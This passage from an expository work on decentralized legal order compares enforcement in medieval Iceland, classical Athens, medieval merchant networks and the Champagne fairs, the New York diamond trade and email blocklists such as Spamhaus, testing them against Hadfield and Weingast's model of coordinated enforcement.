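Thord could claim a share of Orm's property, and he also needed to keep his followers. Sigurðsson explains in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* that farmers could change chieftains, and that a chieftain who refused to help one follower would make the rest doubt his support. Thord sent a signal by turning up armed, as Omar does by boycotting, but it carried different information. A chieftain was supposed to help his followers whether or not their case was sound, so Thord showed others that he was a reliable patron but little about whether the law still suited him.

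Thord's neighbours had the easier job of refusing Orm food and shelter. Helping a full outlaw was an offence, and the Fifth Court tried it with a panel of twelve neighbours. The law excused a host who hadn't known his guest was an outlaw. Unlike the oil buyers, Thord had a reason to punish people who failed to punish, because anyone who hid Orm made the sentence harder to carry out.

The economist David Friedman, in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), pointed to another advantage for the winning side. If Orm and his friends fought back, each new injury gave somebody else a claim against them, and each unpaid judgment drew more people into the coalition against them. But the coalition had to be strong enough to survive the first fights. According to *Grettir's Saga*, the outlaw Grettir held out for about nineteen years, sometimes sheltered by farmers.

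Weak victims could gain the support of such coalitions by transferring their claims. Suppose Orm injures Ketil and owes him 20 cows in compensation. Ketil has only a one in ten chance of collecting, while Thord would have an eight in ten chance. Ignoring costs, the claim is worth an average of 2 cows to Ketil and 16 to Thord, so both gain if Thord buys it for any price in between. Whatever the price, Orm's expected payment rises from 2 cows to 16, so even a victim who sells his claim for little becomes a riskier target.

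Friedman regarded this as a strength of the Icelandic system. Gogłoza agrees that it left virtually nobody completely defenceless, but adds that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms and that sagas sometimes show people using violence to make victims hand over their claims. The sagas are long prose narratives, mostly written in the thirteenth century or later, and many describe events two or three centuries earlier, so they are better evidence that such bargains were familiar than of how often each kind occurred.

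### Keeping one law for the whole island

Before Icelanders began writing their laws down in the winter of 1117–18, they relied on the Lawspeaker's memory. He recited the whole law over three annual assemblies, and the section on court procedure every year. A farmer at the Law Rock heard the rules and could see that chieftains from all over the country were hearing them too. Most Icelanders weren't there and depended on what returning neighbours told them.

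In 999 or 1000, Iceland nearly split between two laws. Christians and pagans at the General Assembly each declared that they no longer shared a law with the other. Both agreed to let the Lawspeaker Þorgeirr, who was still a pagan, decide the law for everyone. He thought about it for a day and a night, got them to promise to accept his decision, and warned that fighting would ruin the country if neither side gave way. He then ruled that everybody must be baptized but that people could still eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants.

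Miller (1991), in *Of Outlaws, Christians, Horsemeat, and Writing*, treats this as a faction threatening to secede from "our law", the Icelanders' name for their legal community. In the model's terms, it is as if Ruth and Omar were about to follow different panels of elders. The story supports Hadfield and Weingast's claim that a group needs one recognized authority, though the surviving account was written more than a century later. The story also shows how such an authority can arise, which their model doesn't explain. Even the Christians accepted a ruling from a pagan official, apparently because they thought having two laws would be worse.

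Once the law was written down, the problem returned in another form, because copies could differ. Under a rule in *Grágás*, the bishops' books take priority over others. If the bishops' books conflict on a point, the one that treats it more fully prevails, and if neither does, the one at Skálholt prevails.

The law also classified revenge. *Grágás and the Legal Culture of Commonwealth Iceland* (Miller 2024) counts the right to kill or avenge a wrong with impunity among the law's key concepts. A wounded man and any companions who had been present at the attack could strike back until the next General Assembly. Others could avenge him only within 24 hours. If a blow left no mark, only the victim could respond, and only immediately. Bystanders could use these limits to judge which killings called for a lawsuit and which they could ignore.

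### How much the courts decided

Miller, in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, treats vengeance, law and peacemaking as parts of one process of feuding. A man could kill, sue and negotiate in the same quarrel, and he felt pressure to answer each injury to protect his honour. Byock (2024), in *Viking Age Iceland*, puts more weight on restraint and argues that advocacy and arbitration tended to cool tempers. Both accounts give formal judgments a smaller role than the story of Ketil and Orm suggests.

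Sigurðsson goes further and argues that arbitration settled almost all major disputes. Chieftains took cases to court mainly to put pressure on opponents, because a judgment was of little use against a man as powerful as the winner. Arbitrators didn't have to follow formal rules of evidence or a standard scale of fines. They looked for a settlement that both sides could accept without losing honour, and the fine partly reflected how much prestige was at stake.

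Around 1180, for example, the wife of a chieftain called Páll Sölvason wounded another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, in the face while trying to gouge out his eye. Páll's side let Sturla name the compensation, and he asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who made Sturla lower his demand. Jón also gave Sturla gifts and offered to foster his son Snorri. The final payment was 30 cows, a figure nobody could have predicted from the law.

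This is a serious problem for Hadfield and Weingast's use of Iceland. If powerful arbitrators decided most important cases by what the parties would tolerate, the clear public rules at the Law Rock didn't settle those cases. The threat of a lawsuit may still have shaped the bargaining. When Hafliði Másson won the right to name his own compensation in about 1120, for instance, the parties first agreed that he couldn't demand outlawry, land or a chieftaincy. Arbitration could therefore change the penalty for a wrong while the law still helped to decide which acts were wrongs.

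In an earlier dispute, which lasted fourteen years, neither Sturla nor the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson was strong enough to enforce a judgment against the other. Courts sentenced both men to three years' exile, and each seized the other's property. The next year Einarr was still in Iceland, and he looted and burned Sturla's farm on his way to the General Assembly. They fought a battle in 1171 and made peace a year later, after the two most powerful chieftains in the country arbitrated.

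### The fall into fewer hands

The Icelandic system depended on having many chieftains. There were originally about forty, so a few could combine and easily outnumber one who ignored a judgment. Each chieftain held a package of rights that included choosing judges, and he could sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir. By about 1220, seven or so chieftains remained, and some controlled whole regions. A single chieftain could then raise a small army, and each possible opponent had much more to lose by fighting him.

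Farmers also lost much of their ability to discipline a chieftain by leaving him, because the nearest other chieftain might be far away. In *The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (1994), the philosopher Roderick Long blames the tithe, a church tax introduced in about 1097. Chieftains owned many of the churches and kept part of the tithe, so they had an income that didn't depend on pleasing followers.

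The remaining chieftains turned to King Hákon of Norway for help. He made them his retainers and gradually took over their chieftaincies, and Icelanders accepted Norwegian rule in 1262–64. Sigurðsson concludes that this brought peace and that royal courts then settled more cases. Friedman estimated that violence in the last half-century before the takeover killed about the same share of the population each year as murder did in the United States in the 1970s. This suggests the breakdown was less bloody than its reputation, though Icelanders found it intolerable.

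Some Icelanders had little legal protection to begin with. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, objects to modern writers who picture Iceland as a society of free farmers. In the early twelfth century, only 4,560 householders in a population of perhaps 60,000 had full political rights. Labourers had to follow their household head's chieftain, and people could castrate or kill vagrants without legal liability. Slaves had no political rights. Historians disagree about whether tenant farmers were free to defy their landlords, so even among householders the choice of chieftain may have been partly a formality.

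### Volunteer prosecutors and mass juries in Athens

Athens had no standing public prosecutor. Only the victim could bring a private suit, or the victim's relatives in cases of homicide. In most public suits, which covered offences such as impiety or embezzling city funds, any willing citizen could prosecute. Some prosecuted to damage a political rival or personal enemy, and in a few kinds of case the city paid a successful prosecutor a share of the money recovered. To discourage frivolous charges, the city fined prosecutors 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a labourer, if they won less than a fifth of the votes.

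Each year the Athenians drew 6,000 jurors by lot from male citizens over thirty. A private case had 201 or 401 jurors and a major public case usually had 501 or more. In the fourth century officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so a litigant had no time to bribe them. No judge instructed the jury. Each side spoke for a fixed time, measured by a water clock, and the jurors voted by secret ballot without discussing the case. They gave no reasons, and the loser couldn't appeal.

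Between 410 and 399 BC the Athenians collected and revised their written laws, displayed them in public, and forbade officials to use any unwritten law. Litigants had to find the laws that supported their case and have a clerk read them out.

The city did use some force of its own. A board called the Eleven ran the prison and supervised executions, and for part of this period the city owned a corps of enslaved archers who kept order at public meetings. But the winner of a private suit usually had to collect the money himself. In *Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, a speech preserved among those of Demosthenes, a man who had been slow to pay describes how his opponents seized fifty of his sheep, raided his farm and fatally injured an old woman who had once been his nurse. He was giving only his side, but he expected the jury to find it believable.

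A man who lost a suit and resisted lawful seizure faced a second suit. If he lost that too, he owed the city as much as he owed his opponent. Debtors to the city lost their rights as citizens, a penalty called *atimia*. Any citizen could act against a debtor who spoke in the Assembly or served on a jury. *Atimia* was milder than full outlawry in Iceland, but it also relied on other people to notice and object.

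### Why jurors heard about a litigant's life

Athenian court speeches contain much that a modern judge would exclude. In a speech by Lysias, a man accused of taking bribes began by listing over 60,000 drachmas that he had spent on festivals and warships. Other speakers attacked an opponent's treatment of his parents or his conduct in battle.

Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast (2015) argued in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* that this practice helped to win citizens' support. The citizens who enforced verdicts had different trades, fortunes and private ideas of what counted as a wrong. If juries had applied only the words of the statutes, the law would not have fit many citizens' situations. Because litigants could tell the whole story, a citizen could expect a future jury to consider the facts that mattered to him. In the model's terms, this raised convergence (r), and with it each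 citizen's reason to help enforce the law. Carugati and colleagues think that regular jury service also taught citizens how juries tended to respond to such arguments.

In *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* (2006), the historian Adriaan Lanni had taken a less favourable view, arguing that verdicts were hard to predict because most juries tailored their judgments to the individual case. She found more restraint in homicide courts and in suits over sea trade, where litigants kept closer to the written contract. This difference suggests that Athenians knew flexibility had drawbacks. A foreign merchant deciding whether to lend money in Athens needed to know what a contract meant, and would gain little from being able to cite his military service to a jury.

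Lanni's *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens* (2009) gives another reason for admitting such material. A man who neglected his parents might never be charged, since somebody had to volunteer to prosecute him, but an opponent could bring up the neglect years later in a dispute over a loan. The courts therefore deterred some conduct that nobody prosecuted directly. This explanation doesn't require verdicts to match every juror's private judgment, and the speeches fit it as well as they fit Carugati and colleagues' account. Nobody recorded what jurors thought, so it's hard to decide between the two explanations.

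### What everybody learned from a verdict

A jury of 501 spread news quickly. Historians often estimate that fourth-century Athens had about 30,000 adult male citizens. A citizen who knew 100 others, drawn at random from that population, had about an 81% chance of knowing at least one juror. Each juror had also watched hundreds of other men hear the same speeches, and bystanders often gathered to listen. People could therefore be confident that others knew the result. A sealed verdict from a small panel would not have given them that confidence.

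In *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), Josiah Ober treats large gatherings of this kind as a way Athenians built common knowledge. But that knowledge covered only the outcome, and they had to guess at the reasons for it. Two jurors could vote to convict for different reasons and draw different lessons about what the next defendant should avoid.

The clearest Athenian case of coordinated enforcement lay outside the courts. In 410 BC, after an attempt to impose a narrow oligarchy, all Athenians swore to kill anyone who overthrew the democracy. David Teegarden argues in *Death to Tyrants!* (2014) that the public oath gave each man reason to expect support if he acted, and that it helped citizens rise against a second oligarchy in 404–403. Other scholars, including Mirko Canevaro and Edward Harris, think the surviving text of the decree requiring the oath is a later forgery, which weakens any argument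 that relies on its details.

Harris also disputes how private Athenian enforcement was. Athens had nothing like a modern police force on any account, but in *The Rule of Law in Action in Democratic Athens* (2013) he points to the many officials who could fine or arrest people, including market inspectors and supervisors of the grain trade. If he is right, fear of officials explains more of the order in Athens than Carugati and colleagues allow.

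Force mattered most to those outside the citizen body. Slaves couldn't prosecute anyone, and their owners punished them privately. Women needed a male guardian to act for them in court, and resident foreigners had only some of a citizen's legal powers. Peace among citizens depended partly on labour they extracted by violence.

### What the two cases show about the model

| Attribute | Iceland | Athens |
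|---|---|---|
| **Public rules** | Lawspeaker recited them, and later books recorded them | Inscriptions and archives |
| **One final answer** | Fifth Court had the last word, but arbitrators settled most major disputes | A single jury vote |
| **Predictable rulings** | Penalties fixed by law, settlements negotiable | Disputed, but probably better in trade cases |
| **Published reasons** | No written opinions | None |
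| **Coverage of enforcers** | Mainly chieftains and householders | Male citizens |

Both societies lasted for long periods without published reasons for court decisions, one of the attributes that Hadfield and Weingast only conjecture. The exclusion of slaves and women fits their view that rules need to serve only the people whose help is needed to enforce them. This is weak evidence, because kingdoms with much stronger rulers excluded the same people.

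In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a joint boycott fails when a trader gains more by cheating than he would lose if every customer left. A chieftain with an army was in a similar position, so the model fits Iceland's collapse. But it takes the number and strength of the enforcers as given, and therefore can't explain or predict the concentration of chieftaincies in so few hands. The law was still public and detailed while this happened, so good rules didn't protect the balance of power they depended on. Athenian democracy ended when Macedon defeated the city in 322 BC and took full citizenship away from poorer men. A theory of how citizens enforce their own rules explains little about defeat by a foreign army.

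Iceland also contradicts the model's prediction that a single absence from a boycott ends the arrangement for good. Icelanders saw powerful men ignore judgments many times and still went back to the courts the next summer. They could often explain a failure by the strength of the loser's friends, so they learned little about the law from it. And unlike Omar, an Icelandic chieftain or an Athenian prosecutor could expect money, honour or revenge from his case, whatever its effect on the rules in future.

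## Medieval merchants: private judges, boycotts and a dispute over the evidence

An Athenian who lost a lawsuit usually went on living among people who knew about it, but a merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair could be in another country before the buyer noticed, and might never meet him again. Medieval merchants still traded over long distances, often on credit, when no state could enforce contracts across borders. Economists have offered two explanations of how they managed this. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proposed that judges kept records of merchants who owed compensation. Avner Greif proposed that members of a trading group told one another about cheats. Historians have challenged the evidence for both explanations.

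### A judge who keeps a list

Lorenzo of Florence and Pieter of Ypres meet at a fair, and each promises to deliver goods that match a sample. Their payoffs, in invented numbers, are as follows, with Lorenzo's first.

| | Pieter is honest | Pieter cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Lorenzo is honest** | 10, 10 | −20, 25 |
| **Lorenzo cheats** | 25, −20 | 0, 0 |

In a single trade between two merchants, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they traded every month, each could punish a cheat by refusing the next deal. If they never meet again, other merchants could refuse to deal with the cheat, but only if they hear what happened. Milgrom and colleagues proved that honest trade can survive constant changes of partner when merchants know enough about one another's past conduct, and that it collapses when partners never meet twice and know nothing about each other's past.

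The proposed remedy is a judge who can't seize anything. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If one merchant then cheats, the other can complain, provided he made this check and was honest himself, and the judge awards him compensation. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal for later merchants to find.

Suppose a check costs 2 and a complaint costs 5. An award is worth 20 to the victim but costs the cheat 25, because he has to sell goods in a hurry to pay it. An honest deal is worth 8 after the cost of the check. If merchants value a deal at the next fair at 0.9 times the value of the same deal today, all of a merchant's future deals are worth 72.

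| Merchant's choice | Payoff from following the system | Payoff from departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check the partner's record** | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0, because there is no honest deal |
| **Refuse a partner with an unpaid judgment** | 0 | −20 from trusting him |
| **Deal honestly** | 10 | 25 − 25 = 0 |
| **Complain about a cheat** | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0 |
| **Pay the award** | 72 − 25 = 47 | 0, because nobody deals with him again |

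Merchants might skip checking a partner's record, since nearly everyone's is clean and keeping cheats out mostly benefits other people. Milgrom and colleagues deal with this free riding by letting the judge hear complaints only from merchants who have checked, so a merchant who hasn't gives his partner a strong reason to cheat him.

Pieter loses nothing by refusing to trade with a defaulter, whereas Omar gave up 20 when he joined the oil boycott. A merchant who is already shut out has no reason to pay a second award, so he would cheat Pieter too. Pieter therefore has reason to join the boycott just to protect himself, even if he doesn't care about the earlier victim or the future of the rules.

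The award has to be between 12 and 57.6. Lorenzo would profit from cheating even after paying a smaller award, and he would rather leave for good than pay a larger one. A victim who expected him to leave wouldn't bother to complain. If merchants valued the next deal at only 0.6 times today's, all their future deals together would be worth 12, and no award could both deter cheating and be small enough that the cheat would pay it.

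The judge could threaten to report falsely that Lorenzo has an unpaid judgment unless he pays a bribe. In one equilibrium, Lorenzo expects that if he pays once, the judge will make the same demand at every fair, so he refuses. He misses one fair, and the judge loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to stop a real defaulter from bribing the judge to hide a judgment. With these numbers, a clean record would let the defaulter gain 23 by cheating once more, and he could offer the judge part of that.

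### News within a group

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could lie about the price or keep the proceeds. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers that might mention God. Greif concluded that the Maghribis mostly hired one another and that an agent who cheated risked losing work from the whole group.

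A merchant has a selfish reason to avoid an agent who cheated somebody else, because keeping that agent honest would cost more than hiring an honest one. Suppose an agent could steal 40, and that honest agents can always find work in the group. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying an honest agent about 4.4 a year more than he could earn outside the group is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat expects nobody else in the group to hire him. If there is a one in five chance each year that his job will end for unrelated reasons, he has less to lose by cheating again, and his employer would have to pay him about 15.6 extra a year.

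This reasoning depends on merchants expecting others besides the victim to react. If they expected only the victim to react, a cheat would have the same prospects as any other agent, and other merchants would have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks that merchants in twelfth-century Genoa had expectations like these and relied more on courts.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) uses the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem to show what shunning could be like. After people accused him of embezzling a Maghribi's money, Abūn complained that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation and that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif cites, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or finding associates. In the private-judge model, a cheat who pays the award keeps a clean record, but nobody had the authority to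 tell the whole Maghribi group to forgive Abūn.

### Who decides what counts as cheating?

Both explanations assume that merchants already agree on what counts as cheating. Milgrom and colleagues give each merchant two moves, one of them already labelled "cheat", and a judge who can always tell which was made. Greif assumes that the group shares an understanding of proper conduct. Neither model explains how people arrive at the common logic that Ruth and Omar needed.

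In real trade, it was less clear what counted as a betrayal. Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He had no legal duty to share the gain, but he did, in Greif's view to protect his reputation. Had he kept the money, other traders might have seen it as the associate's bad luck or as a betrayal.

Greif accepts that courts helped define misconduct among the Maghribis and make it public. When a merchant in Fustat accused a Tunisian trader called Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. Yaḥyā wanted a court to clear him so that the affair would end. Greif thinks Yaḥyā worried less about what the court could do to him than about what other traders would do until it ruled. If so, the court was acting as a classification institution.

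### Who ran the Champagne fairs?

The fairs of Champagne, in what is now northeastern France, helped inspire Milgrom and colleagues' model. The fairs rotated among four towns and formed an almost continuous market. From about 1180 to the 1290s, they were the centre of European long-distance trade.

According to *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011), these fairs had no private judges. The fair-wardens who heard merchants' complaints were officials of the count of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the count's ordinary courts, town courts or church courts. One priory had jurisdiction over the town of Provins for a week each autumn, and its court was so popular with merchants that it sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie argue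 that competition among the courts gave them a reason to treat foreigners fairly.

Milgrom and colleagues had conceded part of this in 1990. They wrote that the judge might be a local official and that the fairs jailed cheats. They also wrote that merchants didn't have to check each other's records, because the authorities controlled who entered and a merchant could presume that anyone inside was in good standing. Defaulters are still excluded in this account, but by the count's officials, who also had a prison.

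The wardens had much less power over a debtor who had gone home. After about 1260, they wrote to the authorities where he was staying and asked them to seize his goods or send him back. After at least three letters had failed, they could threaten to ban that town's merchants from the fairs. In 1299–1300, for example, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor decided the man owed nothing, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London.

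Greif had used the fairs as an example of communities policing their own members to avoid collective punishment. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the threat in this case fell on London, whose court had refused to help, and not on the debtor's fellow Florentines. Enforcement outside Champagne was still decentralized in one sense, because it depended on many town governments each choosing to cooperate, and they often didn't. London stalled the wardens for seven years over another debt, and Florence once told them it was too busy.

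The bans can't explain why the fairs succeeded. Edwards and Ogilvie found only two mentions of them before 1260, neither about an ordinary merchant's debt. They suggest that debtors usually paid because the courts could seize anyone who came back, and staying away meant losing the best market in Europe. Lorenzo made much the same calculation when he weighed paying an award against losing future deals, except that he feared other merchants' refusal to trade with him rather than seizure by the count's officers.

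The fairs declined when the ruler responsible for protecting the merchants turned against them. France annexed Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of Lagny and sold their goods for the king. Tax revenue from the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Wars across Europe later made the decline irreversible.

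### Was there a merchant law?

Milgrom and colleagues also wrote that by the end of the eleventh century a private code, the Law Merchant, governed most commercial transactions in Europe. If it had, merchants from different countries would have shared a public standard for judging one another's conduct.

The legal historian Emily Kadens rejects this story. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens 2015) argues that merchants had little need for a special law, because their trading arrangements were well developed and local governments protected their legal rights. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004) accepts that merchants had customs but argues that these might not have regulated trade successfully without police power behind them. In a passage reproduced by Legal History Blog (2016), Kadens describes custom in its natural state as fluid and uncertain. A merchant from Florence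 could hardly have relied on such customs to predict what a stranger from Ypres would regard as cheating.

Merchants could agree on what counted as a breach without belonging to a Europe-wide legal system. A contract could say how much cloth the seller owed and when, and a town could pass a statute about weights. Merchants still needed somebody to settle disputes over the wording.

*The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) reports that historians have found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. The term "law merchant" appears in medieval English sources but not Continental ones, and it almost always refers to special court procedures for merchants. Some historians think the case against such a law is so conclusive that their colleagues should move on. Some legal scholars and economists still hold the idea, although a recent review of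 the 1990 article, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Truth on the Market), acknowledges doubts that such a code existed.

### Did the Maghribi traders rely on courts?

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally.

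Part of the dispute is about how to translate particular words. Abūn complained about what somebody had heard in a "court" in Jerusalem, and Edwards and Ogilvie took this to mean a court of law. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, such as a reception hall.

In a collection of 745 documents, Greif also found at most six court records that might concern disputes with agents. He compared these with 13 court cases about the estates of agents who died abroad. A merchant left only one estate but might hire many agents, so lawsuits against agents seem to have been rare.

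But a low count is hard to interpret. Agents might seldom have been taken to court because courts were useless against them, or because the threat of a lawsuit kept them honest. Greif himself warns against judging a court by how often people used it.

His evidence about the courts' powers is more persuasive. Traders often served as judges in the Jewish courts, which could not independently force anyone to stand trial. One merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money. The state backed the Muslim courts, but Greif found no case in which one Maghribi used them against another in a dispute over agency.

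The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif points out that Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the Maghribis' main enforcement mechanism in 2008, but by 2012 thought there was too little evidence to establish its relative importance. Greif says he always accepted that the Maghribis used courts. They still disagree about how much the courts mattered for controlling agents and whether European merchants behaved differently.

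The letters are good evidence that some traders shunned people over wrongs done to others, but they don't show that shunning would have been enough without courts. The model of the private judge explains how a public record could make a boycott worthwhile, but its best-known historical case, Champagne, is a poor example of trade without public enforcement.

### Diamond dealers in New York

A modern trade association fits the model better. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. The club's written rules defined which deals were binding, including oral deals made with the customary words of agreement. The arbitrators didn't publish reasons and normally kept their awards secret. But if a member didn't pay an award within ten working days, the club posted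 his picture in its trading hall and told diamond exchanges around the world.

Dealers therefore learned about defaulters without paying for a check each time, and a secret award gave a member who lost a case another reason to pay promptly. But New York courts could also enforce the arbitrators' awards, so even the diamond trade doesn't show how well a boycott would work alone.

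## Email blocklists

The Diamond Dealers Club posted pictures of members who hadn't paid, and dealers elsewhere decided for themselves whether to trade with them. Email blocklists work similarly, on a much larger scale. A blocklist is a published list of parties or addresses that others consult when deciding whom to refuse, and mail servers check such lists before accepting messages. The people who run the lists only publish them, and each server's owner chooses which lists to use and how to treat the addresses on them.

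### How a mail server checks a sender

Most email blocklists use the Domain Name System (DNS), which normally translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the procedure. Suppose a message arrives from the address 192.0.2.99, and the receiving server uses a list published at bad.example.com.

1. The server reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the list's name, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
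2. It looks up that name in DNS, as a browser would look up a website.
3. If the sender isn't on the list, the lookup finds nothing. If the sender is, the reply is a code such as 127.0.0.2.
4. The server can also fetch a short text giving the reason for the listing, and often returns it to the sender in an error message.

The code can show why the address is listed. An operator might use 127.0.0.2 for servers that forward anybody's mail, 127.0.0.4 for computers infected with malicious software, and 127.0.0.6 for addresses in both categories. Most mail servers treat any reply as a listing, regardless of the code.

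The server's owner decides whether the server refuses the message, delays it, or counts the listing as one factor in a spam score. *SPAM* (2011) notes that lookups need very little computing power and that a server can reject spam before it enters the network.

### Why server owners take part

The incentive problem in the oil boycott hardly arises with spam, because a server owner who rejects spam gains immediately, even if nobody else does the same. Omar gave up 20 when he joined the boycott and recovered it only if Ruth joined too.

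The main drawback of blocklists is that users lose mail they want. Suppose rejecting a spam message benefits a server's users by 1 unit and losing a genuine message harms them by 50. Rejecting everything from listed addresses is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 51 of those messages is genuine. A server owner who expects more mistakes can instead count a listing toward a message's spam score. This calculation leaves out harm to the sender of a lost message, who may lose a customer or a job offer but has no say in how the receiving server works.

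A spammer loses little when one small server refuses its email. Refusal becomes a serious sanction when thousands of server owners use the same list, because a hosting company on that list can no longer offer its customers reliable email and so has a reason to evict spammers. None of the owners has to intend this or expect the others to join in. Blocklists are therefore good evidence that a public classifier can coordinate a very large number of enforcers, but they do little to show that people will make sacrifices to punish wrongs done to others.

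### From one private list to Spamhaus

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began listing addresses that had sent them spam or done other things they found objectionable. They first distributed the list to network managers who wanted to block all traffic from those addresses. Many others wanted to block only the email, so Rand and Vixie created a DNS version, which soon became more popular.

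The list worked well against spammers with fixed addresses, who responded by sending mail through other people's unsecured servers and faulty web forms. New lists were then started to catch mail sent in these ways. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, counted more than 700 public lists.

The best-known email blocklists today belong to Spamhaus, an organization founded in 1998. Spamhaus says its data protects 4.5 billion mailboxes and that it analyses 7.5 million addresses a day. The number of people protected is smaller, because many people have several mailboxes.

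An organization with this reach can in effect make rules for everyone who sends email. Generator Labs' *Spamhaus Now Requires HELO and rDNS* describes a requirement that Spamhaus announced in October 2026. A sending server must introduce itself with a valid name, and its address must have a registered name that leads back to the same address. Spamhaus may list servers that don't comply. The requirement matters only because other people's servers reject mail from listed addresses, since Spamhaus has no power to fine senders or switch off their servers.

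### The published norms for operators

Lewis and Sergeant's document sets out what a group of anti-spam researchers considered good practice. It is advice, and nobody has the job of enforcing it. Several of its norms resemble the legal attributes in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

| Attribute in the model | Norm for blocklist operators |
|---|---|
| **Public rules** | State the criteria for adding and removing entries, and follow them |
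| **Published reasons** | Keep a record of the reasons for each listing, preferably public, but without details that would help spammers |
| **Neutrality** | Never charge a listed party for removal |
| **Open hearings** | Offer a private way to request removal, and reply within two days if possible and seven at most |
| **Stability** | Let most listings expire, with no norm on how long the criteria should last |
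| **One final answer** | None |

Under the norms, operators may choose any criteria. Some have listed people for insulting them, and Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong with such "spite listings" as long as the operator discloses the practice. This is consistent with the model, in which bias is harmful mainly because it makes rulings hard to predict. A server owner who dislikes a list's disclosed criteria can use another list.

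Lewis and Sergeant present the norms as a way for operators to gain their users' trust. That fits Hadfield and Weingast's expectation that competition for enforcers favours clear rules and open procedures. But a document about good practice doesn't show how many operators follow it, or whether those who do keep more users.

Listed senders are in a weaker position because they can't switch to a different list. That choice belongs to the owners of the servers that receive their mail. Lewis and Sergeant warn that charging senders for removal comes close to extortion, and they recommend that nobody use lists that do so. *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) blames the division of labour between the operator, who maintains the list, and the server owner, who chooses to use it and doesn't have to answer to users for that choice. The operator can then say that it blocks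 nobody, and the server owner can say that somebody else made the list.

### Innocent senders on listed addresses

A blocklist classifies IP addresses, not the people who misuse them, and several people may use one address. A household or a whole mobile network can share an address at the same time, and an Internet provider can give a spammer's old address to a new customer.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues looked for reused addresses on 151 public blocklists. They explored a file-sharing network to find addresses that several users shared at once, and used logs from a network of measurement devices to find addresses that had passed from one user to another. Between 53% and 60% of the lists contained reused addresses, with about 30,600 to 45,100 listings in all. In the worst cases, a single listing could affect 78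 legitimate users or last 44 days. The lists covered many kinds of abuse besides spam, and most people at home are less exposed than one would expect from these figures because they send email through their provider's server.

IP addresses are shared very unevenly. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that less than 2% of active addresses produced over 40% of total traffic. A mistaken listing can therefore do far more damage at some addresses than at others, although an operator who knows which addresses are heavily shared can treat them with more care. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020), however, concluded that good lists cause minimal collateral damage. Almost half of the blocklisted addresses it examined hosted only one website domain, though more than half hosted at least two.

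Some operators list a whole range of addresses when a few have sent spam, because they expect the rest to do the same or want the host to act. They accept that this harms innocent senders. Lewis and Sergeant allow the practice if the operator discloses it. Touil (2026) reports in *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* that Spamhaus listed several ranges belonging to the hosting company Scaleway in December 2026, and that delivery became less reliable even for some customers with a dedicated address. The wardens of the Champagne fairs used similar pressure when they threatened all of London's merchants because the city's court had refused to help.

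### A lawsuit against Spamhaus

In 2006 e360 Insight, a Chicago email marketing company, sued Spamhaus for repeatedly listing its addresses. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, answered the suit but later withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000. FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) reports that an appeals court let the judgment stand but threw out the damages and the court order against Spamhaus, because e360's sworn statement alone couldn't establish its losses.

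The trial court then awarded $27,002, which the appeals court reduced to three dollars (Hamilton, 2011, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*). By then e360 had gone out of business. Spamhaus (2011) called the outcome a victory, but it had lost by default, so the courts never examined whether the listings were justified. The case shows that a court can threaten a classifier with ruin even if the classifier has no power of its own, and that a listed company may wait five years for a ruling worth almost nothing to it.

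### When a list closes

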